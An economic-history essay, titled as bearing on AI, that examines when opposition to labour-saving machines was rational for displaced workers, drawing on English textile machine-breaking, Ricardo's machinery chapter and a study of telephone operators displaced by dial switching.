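# When opposing a new technology was reasonable for those it harmed: historical cases and their bearing on AI

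## What it means for opposition to be locally rational

A new technology can make a country richer and still leave some of its people poorer for the rest of their lives. Some of those people see the loss coming and try to stop the technology by petition, strike, lawsuit or riot. Historians have studied at length the opposition that arose in England between about 1770 and 1830, when machines took over much of the work of making cloth and threshing grain. The same conflict returned in the twentieth century on farms, in ports and in medicine, and it has now returned with artificial intelligence (AI).

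The British workers and families who attacked spinning machines in the 1770s feared that hand spinners would lose their jobs, and they were right. Hand spinning then employed about 8% of the population, nearly all of them women, according to the economic historian Ben Schneider's estimate in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Machines replaced that work within a few decades, and unemployment and underemployment stayed widespread into at least the 1830s. Yet "Luddite", from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, has become shorthand for a person who unthinkingly refuses new technology, as the historian Carl Griffin notes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, used the word that way when he called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven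 every single day", WXPR reported in *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026).

Opposition to a technology is locally rational when it serves the opponents' own interests, given what they knew and the options they had, regardless of the technology's effect on society as a whole. Workplace safety practitioners use a related idea, the "local rationality principle", which holds that people do what is reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and what they are attending to at the time, and that their actions often look foolish only in hindsight. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* traces the principle to the philosopher Karl Popper. Safety practitioners also reject the idea that there was a correct decision to find. That goes too far for opposition to technology, because fighting a technology can be a poor choice even given what the opponents knew.

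In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), the economist Joel Mokyr argued that resistance to new techniques usually comes from rational people protecting their own welfare, so phobia or blind attachment to custom isn't needed to explain it. He extended the term "rent-seeking", which means using politics to gain income the market would not provide, to include "loss-avoidance". Mokyr acknowledged that some people object to a technology for religious or cultural reasons, but he set those reasons aside to see how much self-interest alone could explain, and the tests below do the same.

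### Four tests

Opposition by people who turned out to be right about their own fate passes four tests:

1. The opponents foresaw the harm.
2. The harm fell on the opponents themselves.
3. They had no better option.
4. Opposing was worth its cost.

Workers could foresee the harm without much theory when they could watch a machine do the work they were paid for. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson in Wimbledon, then a rural parish outside London, installed a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops with it. A farming journal of the time, quoted by Griffin, reported that the local labourers "felt the conviction of what that tended to" and threatened to burn the machine.

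Only later events can show whether the harm fell on the opponents. People can act rationally on a forecast that proves false, but requiring that the opponents were actually harmed separates those who were reasonable and right from those who were only reasonable. The requirement also excludes people who fought on someone else's behalf and many machine-breakers who had no objection to the machines themselves. When miners near Newcastle struck in 1789, for example, strikers wrecked pithead gear and someone smashed the pumping engines at nearby collieries. Those engines replaced no one, and deep mining was impossible without them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, whom Griffin follows here, read much early machine-breaking as a way of forcing concessions from employers.

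Of the requirements, outsiders most often doubt that opponents had no better option, because they assume that a worker can retrain. Woollen workers in Leeds answered this objection in a 1786 newspaper petition against scribbling machines, which prepared fleece for spinning (reprinted by Modern History Sourcebook as *Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786*). They asked who would support their families while they learned another trade, and warned that by the end of a second apprenticeship "another machine may arise, which may take away that business also".

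The strength of that argument depends on what else the workers could do, and the scribbling machine offers a comparison. Griffin reports that in Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that journeymen did in a clothier's workshop, and people there broadly accepted the machines after some initial opposition. In the west of England, it was the whole occupation of specialist men whom the large clothiers employed directly, and resistance was fiercer and lasted longer. The two regions differed in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people fight hardest when they have nothing to fall back on.

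### When opposing is worth its cost

An inequality makes the cost test exact. Opposition pays when

q × f × (L − G) > c

L is the loss that the technology brings its opponents over their remaining lives, and G is the gains from it that reach them, so L − G is their net loss if they do nothing. Opposing the technology adds q to the chance of success, and success averts a share f of the net loss, so the left side is the loss they can expect to avoid by opposing it. On the right, c is the expected cost of opposing. This comparison is a simple case of the standard account of choice under risk, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, on which a perfectly rational person maximises utility. It is simplified because it treats money as utility, whereas a family near starvation would weigh the loss of its last income far more heavily than the amount suggests.

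Most of L is usually displacement, the loss of work or earnings when a machine takes over tasks that people were paid to do. It falls mainly on incumbents, the people already working in the trade when the technology arrives. G covers cheaper goods, any compensation, growth in the old trade, and wages from new tasks, meaning paid work that did not exist before the technology and that raises demand for labour. Crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first spinning jennies (machines that spun several threads at once) in 1768 and 1769, but the resistance soon died down because, as Griffin explains, the expanding cotton industry employed the workers whom the jennies would otherwise have displaced. For the country as a whole, G was much smaller. By Schneider's figures, the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and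 boys.

The term q includes only the chance of success that opposition adds. If a machine was going to fail anyway, its opponents gained nothing by fighting it. The share f is often well below one, because opponents more often delay a technology than stop it. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s. A ten-year delay would avert the whole loss for a worker with ten working years left, but only about a quarter of it for one with forty, so old and young workers in the same trade can reasonably disagree about whether to fight. The term c includes lost wages, prison and even death. In a first attempt to destroy a spinning mill at Birkacre in Lancashire in the late 1770s, two attackers were shot dead and a third drowned.

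To illustrate the rule with invented figures, in weeks of wages per worker, let L be 200 and G be 40, so that each worker stands to lose 160 on balance. Suppose opposition raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points (q = 0.25), and success would avert half of the loss (f = 0.5). The expected gain from opposition is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 160 = 20. A petition and a short strike that cost each worker 5 weeks' wages are worth it. A riot with a one-in-ten chance of a punishment as bad as losing 500 weeks' wages is not, because c is then 50. If the employer offers severance pay of 120, G rises to 160 and the expected gain from opposition falls to 5, so even the petition and strike no longer bring a net gain.

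Nobody in 1779 knew the exact value of q, and historians cannot recover it. But the rule still separates the size of the loss, the chance of success and the penalty for opposing, which people tend to confuse. Opposition with a slim chance of success can be reasonable if the loss is large enough, though the risk of being hanged for it can outweigh even a large loss.

### A group's interest and a member's

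The figure of 20 in the example holds only if the workers act together. Suppose there are 100 workers, each loses 5 by taking part, and together they raise the chance of success by 0.25, with each contributing equally. Every worker then comes out 15 ahead in expectation. But one worker alone adds only 0.0025 to the chance of success, which is worth 0.0025 × 0.5 × 160 = 0.2 to that worker, less than the 5 lost by taking part. Each worker therefore does better to stay at home and let the other 99 take the risk. If they all reason this way, nobody opposes the machine, even though they would all be better off in expectation if they opposed it together.

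This is the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Mokyr is right that losers who receive no compensation "have an interest to band together", but that shared interest is not enough to make them do it. Each member also needs a personal reason to take part, which may be loyalty to workmates or fear of them. When cloth workers in Wiltshire struck in 1802 against gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth by machine, the strikers threatened those who refused to join. Such threats are ugly, but they solve the free-rider problem by making it risky to stay out of the strike.

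Workers who lived near each other and already had a club or a union could act on losses that scattered workers had to put up with, so a lack of protest in a trade is weak evidence that its workers were content.

### Being right, and about what

A forecast that comes true was reasonable only if the forecaster had grounds for it at the time, since a person who expects ruin from every new machine will eventually be right about one. The Leeds petitioners printed their grounds. They counted 170 scribbling machines in the district south-west of the town. Each machine, running night and day, did the work of twenty men and needed eight to tend it, so each put twelve men out of work, or 2,040 in all. They guessed that the other districts together had about as many machines, and arrived at a total of "full four thousand men".

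Anyone could check that arithmetic, and it looks like a fair estimate of how many scribblers' jobs the machines replaced. But it leaves out G, because the petitioners made no allowance for work that cheaper cloth might create or for other jobs in the same workshops. They also predicted, without any arithmetic, that the nation would lose population and trade, and neither happened. They reasoned carefully about the effects they could observe in their own workshops, but badly about the effects on the wider economy.

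Opponents of a technology can be right that it will harm them but wrong that it will harm society. Economists have two standard tests for whether a change benefits society. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mokyr calls such changes in production technology "extremely rare". The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is looser. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully, whether or not they do so. If the 100 workers in the earlier example lose 160 each, or 16,000 in all, and the machine's owners and customers gain 30,000, the machine passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. It is a Pareto improvement only if the winners pay each worker at least 160, which they seldom do. Without that payment, the workers have good reason to fight the machine even though it brings a net gain of 14,000. Opponents can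 also be wrong about both their own loss and the effect on society, or can win and do terrible harm to other people.

### Exit, voice and consent

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to decline, exit (leaving) and voice (protesting). Markets mostly offer exit. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), Mokyr pointed out that a buyer can vote for a new technique by paying for it but cannot vote against it, since declining to buy does not stop others from buying. Exit is even worse for displaced workers, because leaving the trade is the loss they wanted to avoid.

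That leaves voice, which works only if someone other than the market decides. Mokyr models a society's choice of technology as a weighted mix of three procedures: the market, a vote, and the judgment of some smaller body, which might be a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or a violent mob. These procedures can give opposite answers. A machine that helps a few rich customers and harms many poor workers could win in the market, where influence depends on money, but lose in a vote, where everyone counts equally. People who expect to lose in the market will therefore try to shift the weight towards the other two procedures, so much of the fighting over technology is about who gets to decide.

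People who will bear a risk or loss from a change often demand that nobody impose it without their consent, meaning informed and voluntary agreement, given individually or through representatives. Employers have sometimes bought this consent through buyouts, in which workers give up job controls or resistance in return for money or guarantees. But requiring everyone's consent creates a holdout problem, in which one person can block a widely beneficial change or demand an excessive price for agreeing.

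Few governments wait for unanimity, but they can still make legitimate decisions. A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept it because of how it was made, even if they dislike the result. A parliament that gives weavers a fair hearing and then votes against them may decide legitimately without their consent. An employer who gets every worker to sign a buyout by threatening to sack those who refuse has neither real consent nor legitimacy.

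### Cases chosen because the opponents were right

The hand spinners were chosen as an example because their forecast came true, so cases like theirs cannot show how often opponents' forecasts come true. Estimating that would require a list of technologies that people opposed, compiled without regard to how each case turned out.

Such a list would be hard to compile even for England, where the records are good. Griffin warns that threats and grumbling rarely reached the archive, and that the known cases are probably a small part of the total. In many places labourers worked alongside threshing machines for decades before 1830 without any recorded collective opposition. Some of the missing opponents will have been right but unable to organise. Others will have complained, found other work and forgotten about it. Nobody knows which group was larger, so it is unclear which way the surviving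 record is biased.

Schneider calls hand spinning atypical because it employed so many people and because output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. He accepts that most new technologies have not caused disruption on that scale. But he says many economists, including Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale, long-term unemployment, and one well-documented case is enough to count against that view. He and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have since found other notable examples of machines replacing jobs, some followed by long-term unemployment. Estimating how often people's fears of a new technology came true would also require counting the feared technologies that did them no harm.

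## How a machine can raise profits and output while making some workers poorer

David Ricardo's classic account of how machinery can harm workers was a retraction. In 1819 he had told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain why he no longer thought so. Nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the collapse of handloom weavers' earnings, which Parliament heard about repeatedly while he was a member, probably prompted the change.

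He had earlier reasoned that if a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. The capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would want a return on it, so he would hire the same amount of labour to make something else. Wages would hold up, and everyone would gain from cheaper stockings.

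Ricardo came to think he had been wrong to assume that whenever the net produce rose, the gross produce rose too. The gross produce is everything a business or a country makes in a year, and the net produce is the part left for profit and rent after the cost of supporting the workers. Owners choose machines to increase the net produce, but the number of workers a country can employ depends on the gross produce.

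### Ricardo's example

Ricardo imagined a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities, with a capital of £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which support his workers for the year. They produce goods worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit, a 10% return on his capital, and spends the remaining £13,000 on the next year's wages.

One year the employer has half his men build a machine while the other half go on producing food and necessities, all at their usual wages. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. With his buildings and tools, worth £7,000, that makes £22,000, so he can take his usual £2,000 and still own £20,000. But the £2,000 has to come out of the goods, because he cannot consume the machine, and only £5,500 is left to employ labour.

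| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

If all the men earn the same wage, 58 in every 100 lose their jobs. The losses come after a year's delay, and some of the men who lose their jobs may have built the machine on full pay.

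The capitalist's profit is still £2,000, but Ricardo gave two reasons to adopt the machine. The first person to use one makes large profits until competitors copy it, and afterwards the same £2,000 buys more because goods are cheaper. It makes no difference to the capitalist whether the gross produce is £15,000 or £7,500.

In this example total output falls, but Ricardo added a case in which it can rise. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a larger harvest if he fed horses with the food that supports fifty of them. He makes the switch and the farm produces more. Unless the extra income is large enough to employ the men as well as the horses, some of the men are left without work.

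Ricardo concluded that the labouring class's belief that machinery "frequently" harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error" but agreed with correct economics. But he thought every class would gain if a machine raised the net produce so much that the gross produce did not fall.

### What the result depends on

Ricardo's argument that a machine can harm workers depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that wages come out of a fixed stock, so whatever the owner puts into a machine he takes away from labour. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) calls this Ricardo's "wage-fund" theory and stresses that he thought the harmful case rather restrictive. The second is that the machine is discovered suddenly and widely used, which Ricardo said he had imagined only to make the principle clear. In practice, he thought,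 inventions came gradually and mostly absorbed new savings rather than capital that already employed people.

Ricardo's exact figures need further conditions that he left unstated. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked backwards from the figures to find conditions that fit. In their reconstruction, the machine suits only land of middling quality. The worst land in use sets the rate of profit, and farming there goes on as before, so profit stays at 10%. The farmer buys the machine expecting to earn more, but landlords soon take the gain in higher rents. These conditions are strong, but Freni and Salvadori say they serve to isolate the effect and do not make it rare.

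In their version, the jobs could also come back. If the landlords spend their new rents on luxuries that workers make by hand, an extra £8,250 of rent replaces all £7,500 of lost wages. If making the luxuries also takes fixed capital, employment may stay lower. Ricardo had similarly noticed that a landlord who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on furniture, so labourers have an interest in how the rich spend their money.

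### Later savings and the flight of capital

Ricardo expected displaced workers to find work again eventually. Cheaper goods would let capitalists live as well as before on less money and save the difference. Those savings would become new capital, which employs labour. He wrote that the savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the income originally lost.

Ricardo did not say how soon the lost wages would return, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If the capitalist saves half his profit each year, spends all of the savings on hiring, and earns 10% on the growing total, the £7,500 in wages returns in about seven years. If he saves a tenth of his profit, it takes about 32 years. Both estimates are optimistic, because Ricardo also expected a growing share of new capital to go into machines. Seven years might be a reasonable wait for a man of twenty, but a man of forty would spend the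 rest of his working life waiting 32 years.

Ricardo also qualified his argument by warning governments that capitalists would take their capital abroad if the state kept them from profiting from machinery at home. Workers would then lose even the jobs that capital invested in machines still provides. A country that refused machines while others used them would also trade at a disadvantage, exchanging goods that took two days' labour for goods that took one.

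In the £20,000 example, £5,500 remains for wages if the owner installs the machine, and nothing remains if he moves all his capital abroad. A legislature concerned with the number of jobs should therefore prefer the machine. But the workers it displaces lose their wages in both cases. If the owner would respond to a ban by leaving, even a successful campaign would avert none of their loss (f is zero in the inequality given earlier), so his threat to leave matters when they decide whether to fight. How seriously they should take it depends on the business. Ricardo's capitalist was already making 10% without the machine and could not move his fields abroad, so his workers would have less reason to believe such a threat.

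Workers can also ask for less than a ban, such as a slower introduction of the machine or a share of the gains for the people it puts out of work. Neither demand drives capital away as long as the owner still earns more by staying. Ricardo gave a good reason for a state not to prohibit machinery, but that reason doesn't justify making displaced workers bear the loss without compensation.

### Average and marginal productivity

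The modern version of the argument relies on the difference between average and marginal productivity instead of a fixed stock of wages. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers, and marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. Employers decide whom to hire, and at what wage, based on marginal productivity.

In a hypothetical workshop, ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, an average of 10 each, and an eleventh weaver with a loom would add about 10 more. The owner then installs machines that make 120 pieces a week with only four workers, an average of 30 each. A fifth worker would find every machine already attended and might add 2 pieces by clearing jams. Output has risen by 20% and output per worker has tripled, but one more worker now adds only a fifth as much cloth as before.

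The average wage in an economy equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, the average wage falls from 60 to 54. Economists often assume that average and marginal productivity rise together. The two are always proportional in the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard textbook formula for output. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that in theory they need not rise together, and that automation in particular makes them diverge.

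Two things can make up for the loss. The first is growing demand, either for the cheaper product or for something that goes with it, as when cheap machine-spun yarn created a boom in handloom weaving. How far this helps depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. The second is the creation of new tasks, which raise how much an extra worker can add to output. Acemoglu and Johnson consider this more powerful, but they argue that new tasks were not central to British industrialisation until the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. They add that workers also need the power to bargain for a share of the gains, which few British workers had at the time.

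In a model by Acemoglu and his colleague Pascual Restrepo, automation makes labour cheap and plentiful, which gives firms a reason to invent new tasks for workers. The recovery in that model therefore begins with displaced workers in a weak position. Firms may also hire different people for the new work, and economy-wide averages cannot show whether they do.

### The telephone operators

The best evidence on that point comes from the United States. In 1920 the telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators, nearly all of them women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T replaced most local operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) traced what happened to the operators and to the young women who came after them.

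The switch to dial suits such a study because it was abrupt and happened at different times in different cities. It took minutes, and in cities of up to 100,000 people it usually covered the whole town at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch in 261 of these smaller cities, all by 1940. They compared these cities with more than 2,500 others that had not yet switched.

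Individual women were harder to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that users of a genealogy website had linked to census records to follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the operators did worse, relative to these neighbours, in cities that had switched to dial.

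Operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to hold the same job ten years later. Operators elsewhere were more likely than their neighbours to be doing that job, and in the affected cities this gap was about a third smaller. Few of the displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Among those still working, displaced operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5% less on average.

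The averages are modest partly because many operators would soon have left anyway. Turnover ran as high as 40% a year, and many women of the time stopped working as they grew older. The loss fell hardest on the minority who had made a career of the job. The figures also omit pay cuts within an occupation, because they measure pay by what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, and they omit unemployment that ended before the next census. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, found that after a year 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

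The company had talked of retraining the operators. But in Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum wrote about an earlier version of the study and concluded that most were "left to fend for themselves". They also had little means of protest, because company unions had replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s.

Young women who reached working age after the change fared much better. The number of young operators fell at once by 50% to 80%, eliminating nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. Yet the estimated change in the share of that group in work is close to zero. The estimate is imprecise, so a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs is unlikely but possible. More of these women became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for lower pay. The youngest were more likely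 to end up in restaurants.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as the theory of new tasks predicts. But in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the change to dial.

A thirty-year-old telephone operator who expected the dial telephone to damage her own prospects was right, though it mostly did not damage those of girls still at school. The switch to dial affected a small part of the workforce, in cities where office work was already growing, so younger workers may not fare as well when a technology affects a larger share of jobs.

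### Gains that come too late

Wages eventually caught up with productivity during the Industrial Revolution, but Mokyr and colleagues note that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

Historians disagree about when average real wages in Britain began to rise. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, one set of estimates puts the start well into the 1810s and others put it in the middle or late 1820s, but historians widely agree that wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. A worker who was twenty in 1785 would have been about fifty at the earliest of these dates and about seventy at the last. These wage figures are averages for the whole economy, and people whose trade had disappeared could expect less.

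For such a worker, most of the gains from machinery came too late to offset his loss, unless he also cared about his children's future earnings. Mokyr and colleagues observe that the children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. But they also say that economists of the day essentially failed to foresee whole new industries, so a weaver in 1815 had no good reason to count on them.

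## Textile machine-breaking in England

Between the 1770s and the 1820s, English hand spinners, framework knitters, croppers and hand-loom weavers fought machines or the way employers used them. In 1811 and 1812 the knitters, croppers and weavers acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a fictitious leader. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) retells the story that Ludd was a Nottinghamshire apprentice who, when told to "square his needles", flattened his knitting frame with a hammer. The trades that used his name differed in their machines and grievances, and some foresaw their future better than others.

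### Hand spinners and the large jennies

A woman could spin at home between other jobs, and when farms had no work for her, spinning could be her only way to earn. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, did this work around 1770, probably more than in any other job outside farming. Machines then removed nearly all the labour from spinning. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Acemoglu and Johnson give 2,000 hours for the spinning mule of 1780 and 300 for the power-assisted mules of about 1795.

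People objected most to the larger machines. A family could work a small jenny at home, but the powered jennies and water frames of the 1770s needed a mill and an owner with capital. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines "generally in the Hands of the Rich". A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

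In the cotton districts, the riots stopped after 1779 because displaced spinners found other work in the growing trade, often in weaving. But most hand spinners lived elsewhere and spun wool or flax, and Schneider's evidence suggests they fared much worse.

No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Around 1770, the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797, Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834, when a royal commission on poor relief questioned parishes across the country, factories had taken over spinning entirely. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and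 19% said work was seasonal. Some of this last group also called it scarce.

Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

These replies show that work was scarce, but they do not prove that machines were the reason. The long farming depression after the Napoleonic Wars could also have reduced women's work. But some parishes cited the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and a farming depression would not explain why spinning disappeared from every matched place. Schneider disputes the suggestion that women chose to leave paid work for housework or leisure, and the replies do not fit it either, because the parishes reported a shortage of jobs.

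Mokyr and other economists doubt that technology has caused lasting mass unemployment. They point out that people had similar fears in the 1960s, when unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. This is good evidence about the 1960s, but their doubts about the Industrial Revolution rested mainly on a lack of data. Schneider has now supplied some, though he cannot say exactly how many women lost their work permanently.

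The loss of spinning work hurt whole families. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett described Cotswold villages where women had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney, work that was "all now gone". Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that people of the time blamed farm labourers' poverty on high birth rates when much of it came from the loss of their wives' earnings. Historians overlooked the spinners too, which Schneider, in *Stranded spinsters*, attributes partly to the fact that nearly all of them were women and children working at home with simple equipment. The spinners were the largest of the four groups but resisted for the shortest time, probably because these same conditions made it hard for them to organise. Griffin notes that men did almost all the machine-breaking.

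### Framework knitters and cheap stockings

In 1811 the Luddites broke stocking frames, machines their own trade had used for two centuries. Most knitters in the villages around Nottingham rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work. They knitted for hosiers, merchants who gave out the work and paid by the piece.

Randall describes several pressures on the knitters' pay. The market for stockings and lace was shrinking, so hosiers cut piece rates. People from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which brought in more knitters. Some hosiers had also begun to make "cut-ups", stockings cut from a flat sheet of knitted cloth and sewn up the back, whereas a proper stocking came off the frame as a tube. Women and apprentices could make the cloth for cut-ups on a wide frame with little training.

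Wide frames had long produced other goods, such as pantaloons, without dispute. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December 1811 that people were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods made on them. The knitters expected cut-ups to ruin the trade's reputation and lower the price of skilled work. They also believed the law was on their side, since a charter from Charles II allowed only properly made stockings and provided for destroying frames that made fraudulent ones.

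Early in 1811, knitters at Arnold, north of Nottingham, began by taking the jack-wires out of frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin, they left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. When the hosiers refused to give way, a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames at Arnold in one night in March. Two weeks later, a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices for proper work. That agreement lasted through the summer but failed as trade worsened, and the attacks resumed in November on a larger scale. At Bulwell, one of the attackers was shot dead before the others got into a hosier's house, where they smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone.

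More hosiers agreed to pay higher rates that winter, but nobody could make the rest follow, and hosiers who paid the full rate had to compete with others who paid less. The knitters needed a rule that bound the whole trade. In the spring of 1812 they gathered over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate it. The Commons weakened the bill, and the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the home secretary, hoped that nobody would attempt to bring "such principle" before the House again.

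The knitters were right about the wage cuts. Thomas Hayne, an established hosier, admitted that some other hosiers were provoking their workers by cutting wages and paying them in goods. But a ban on cut-ups could not have revived a shrinking market, so the knitters probably overestimated how much of their loss it would prevent.

### Croppers and the shearing frame

Croppers, called shearmen in the west of England, finished woollen cloth by raising its nap and trimming it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill raised the nap and the shearing frame trimmed it, so together they replaced almost all of a cropper's work. Randall writes that the frames "would entirely destroy their trade", and of the four groups, the croppers had the clearest reason to expect ruin.

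The croppers also had a lot to lose. "An able workman will earn great wages," wrote a contemporary quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*. The same writer called most croppers idle and dissolute, and thought masters had come to want the machines because croppers were unreliable in busy times. Cotton workers displaced from one process could often move to another, but in the woollen trade, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*, "there could be no hope that manufacture would expand". In the earlier inequality, L was large and G was close to zero.

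An old statute prohibited gig mills, and for years the croppers tried to have it enforced. During the Wiltshire strike of 1802, which began at Warminster, some shearmen burned mills and farm property belonging to the clothiers. Farm labourers refused to help put out the fires. Legal attempts to have the machines declared a nuisance failed, but wages rose for a while in some places and many mills stopped. Griffin reports that, apart from the keenest innovators, Wiltshire clothiers did not adopt gig mills or shearing frames for several years.

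In 1806 a parliamentary committee declined to recommend enforcing the ban on gig mills, and the old law did not cover shearing frames, which were newer. In 1809 Parliament removed the workers' legal grounds for opposing the machines by repealing the protective laws for the woollen trades, including one that barred employers from hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. A few large Yorkshire manufacturers were already installing shearing frames, and when trade slumped, smaller masters reluctantly bought them to keep up.

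In February 1812, armed croppers with blackened faces began breaking the frames around Huddersfield. They chose their targets carefully. At Honley, James Brook had taken his new frame apart before they came, so they smashed the parts but left his hand shears undamaged. By early April, most of the small masters who owned frames had dismantled them or lost them to the attacks.

The large mills were harder to attack. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds, slept there, and kept soldiers there at night. Perhaps 150 men attacked it, but they failed in twenty minutes, and two of them died of their wounds. Later that month, croppers shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, who had reportedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

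The successful raids on small workshops could save croppers' jobs only if the large mills stopped using the machines too. A small master who gave up his frame still had to compete with Cartwright's mill, so he would eventually have to buy another frame or go out of business.

### Hand-loom weavers and the power loom

Cheap machine-spun yarn brought a boom in weaving. The number of hand-loom weavers in the cotton trade rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and in their best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer, according to Allen.

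Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, in the series Acemoglu and Johnson use. This collapse probably changed Ricardo's mind. Cotton factory workers' weekly earnings stayed at about 120 pence from 1806 to 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less.

The weavers asked Parliament for help before they attacked any looms in 1812. One of their petitions supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures, but Parliament gave them only a select committee in 1808, which Griffin calls "a toothless sop". When they held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two weavers dead. A strike in 1808 raised their pay by 20%, but they lost the increase when trade stagnated in late 1810.

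By then power looms could weave coarse calico at a profit, and the weavers expected them to end home weaving. Attempts to negotiate limits on the looms failed. In April 1812 crowds broke looms at Stockport, burned down a mill with about 170 steam looms at Westhoughton, and twice attacked Daniel Burton's mill at Middleton. Burton's firm said it would stop using its looms, reportedly because the insurers would not cover its losses. No other manufacturer gave way. In 1826, during another slump, rioters in east Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days, but by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000.

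### How much of the weavers' loss the machine caused

The timing of the fall in pay is awkward for anyone who blames it all on the power loom.

| | Weekly earnings of hand-loom weavers | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | very few |
| 1813 | no figure | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830–33 | 75 pence (1830) | about 240,000 | at least 100,000 (1833) |

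By Allen's figures, a power loom of about 1820 moved its shuttle roughly as fast as a good hand weaver, though mills ran longer hours. If each power loom did the work of two hand weavers, those of 1813 did the work of 4,800, about 2% of the number working by hand, and those of 1820 did the work of 28,300, about 12%. Yet some 85% of the fall in hand weavers' earnings between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820.

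A machine that produces a small share of output can still affect everyone's pay, because cloth from either kind of loom sells at the same price and an employer can threaten to switch. That could explain part of the fall in pay in the late 1810s, but it is much less plausible for the years before 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson's average for the whole cotton industry implies that weavers earned roughly 165 pence in 1815, so about half of the fall to 1820 had happened by then, while power looms were still rare.

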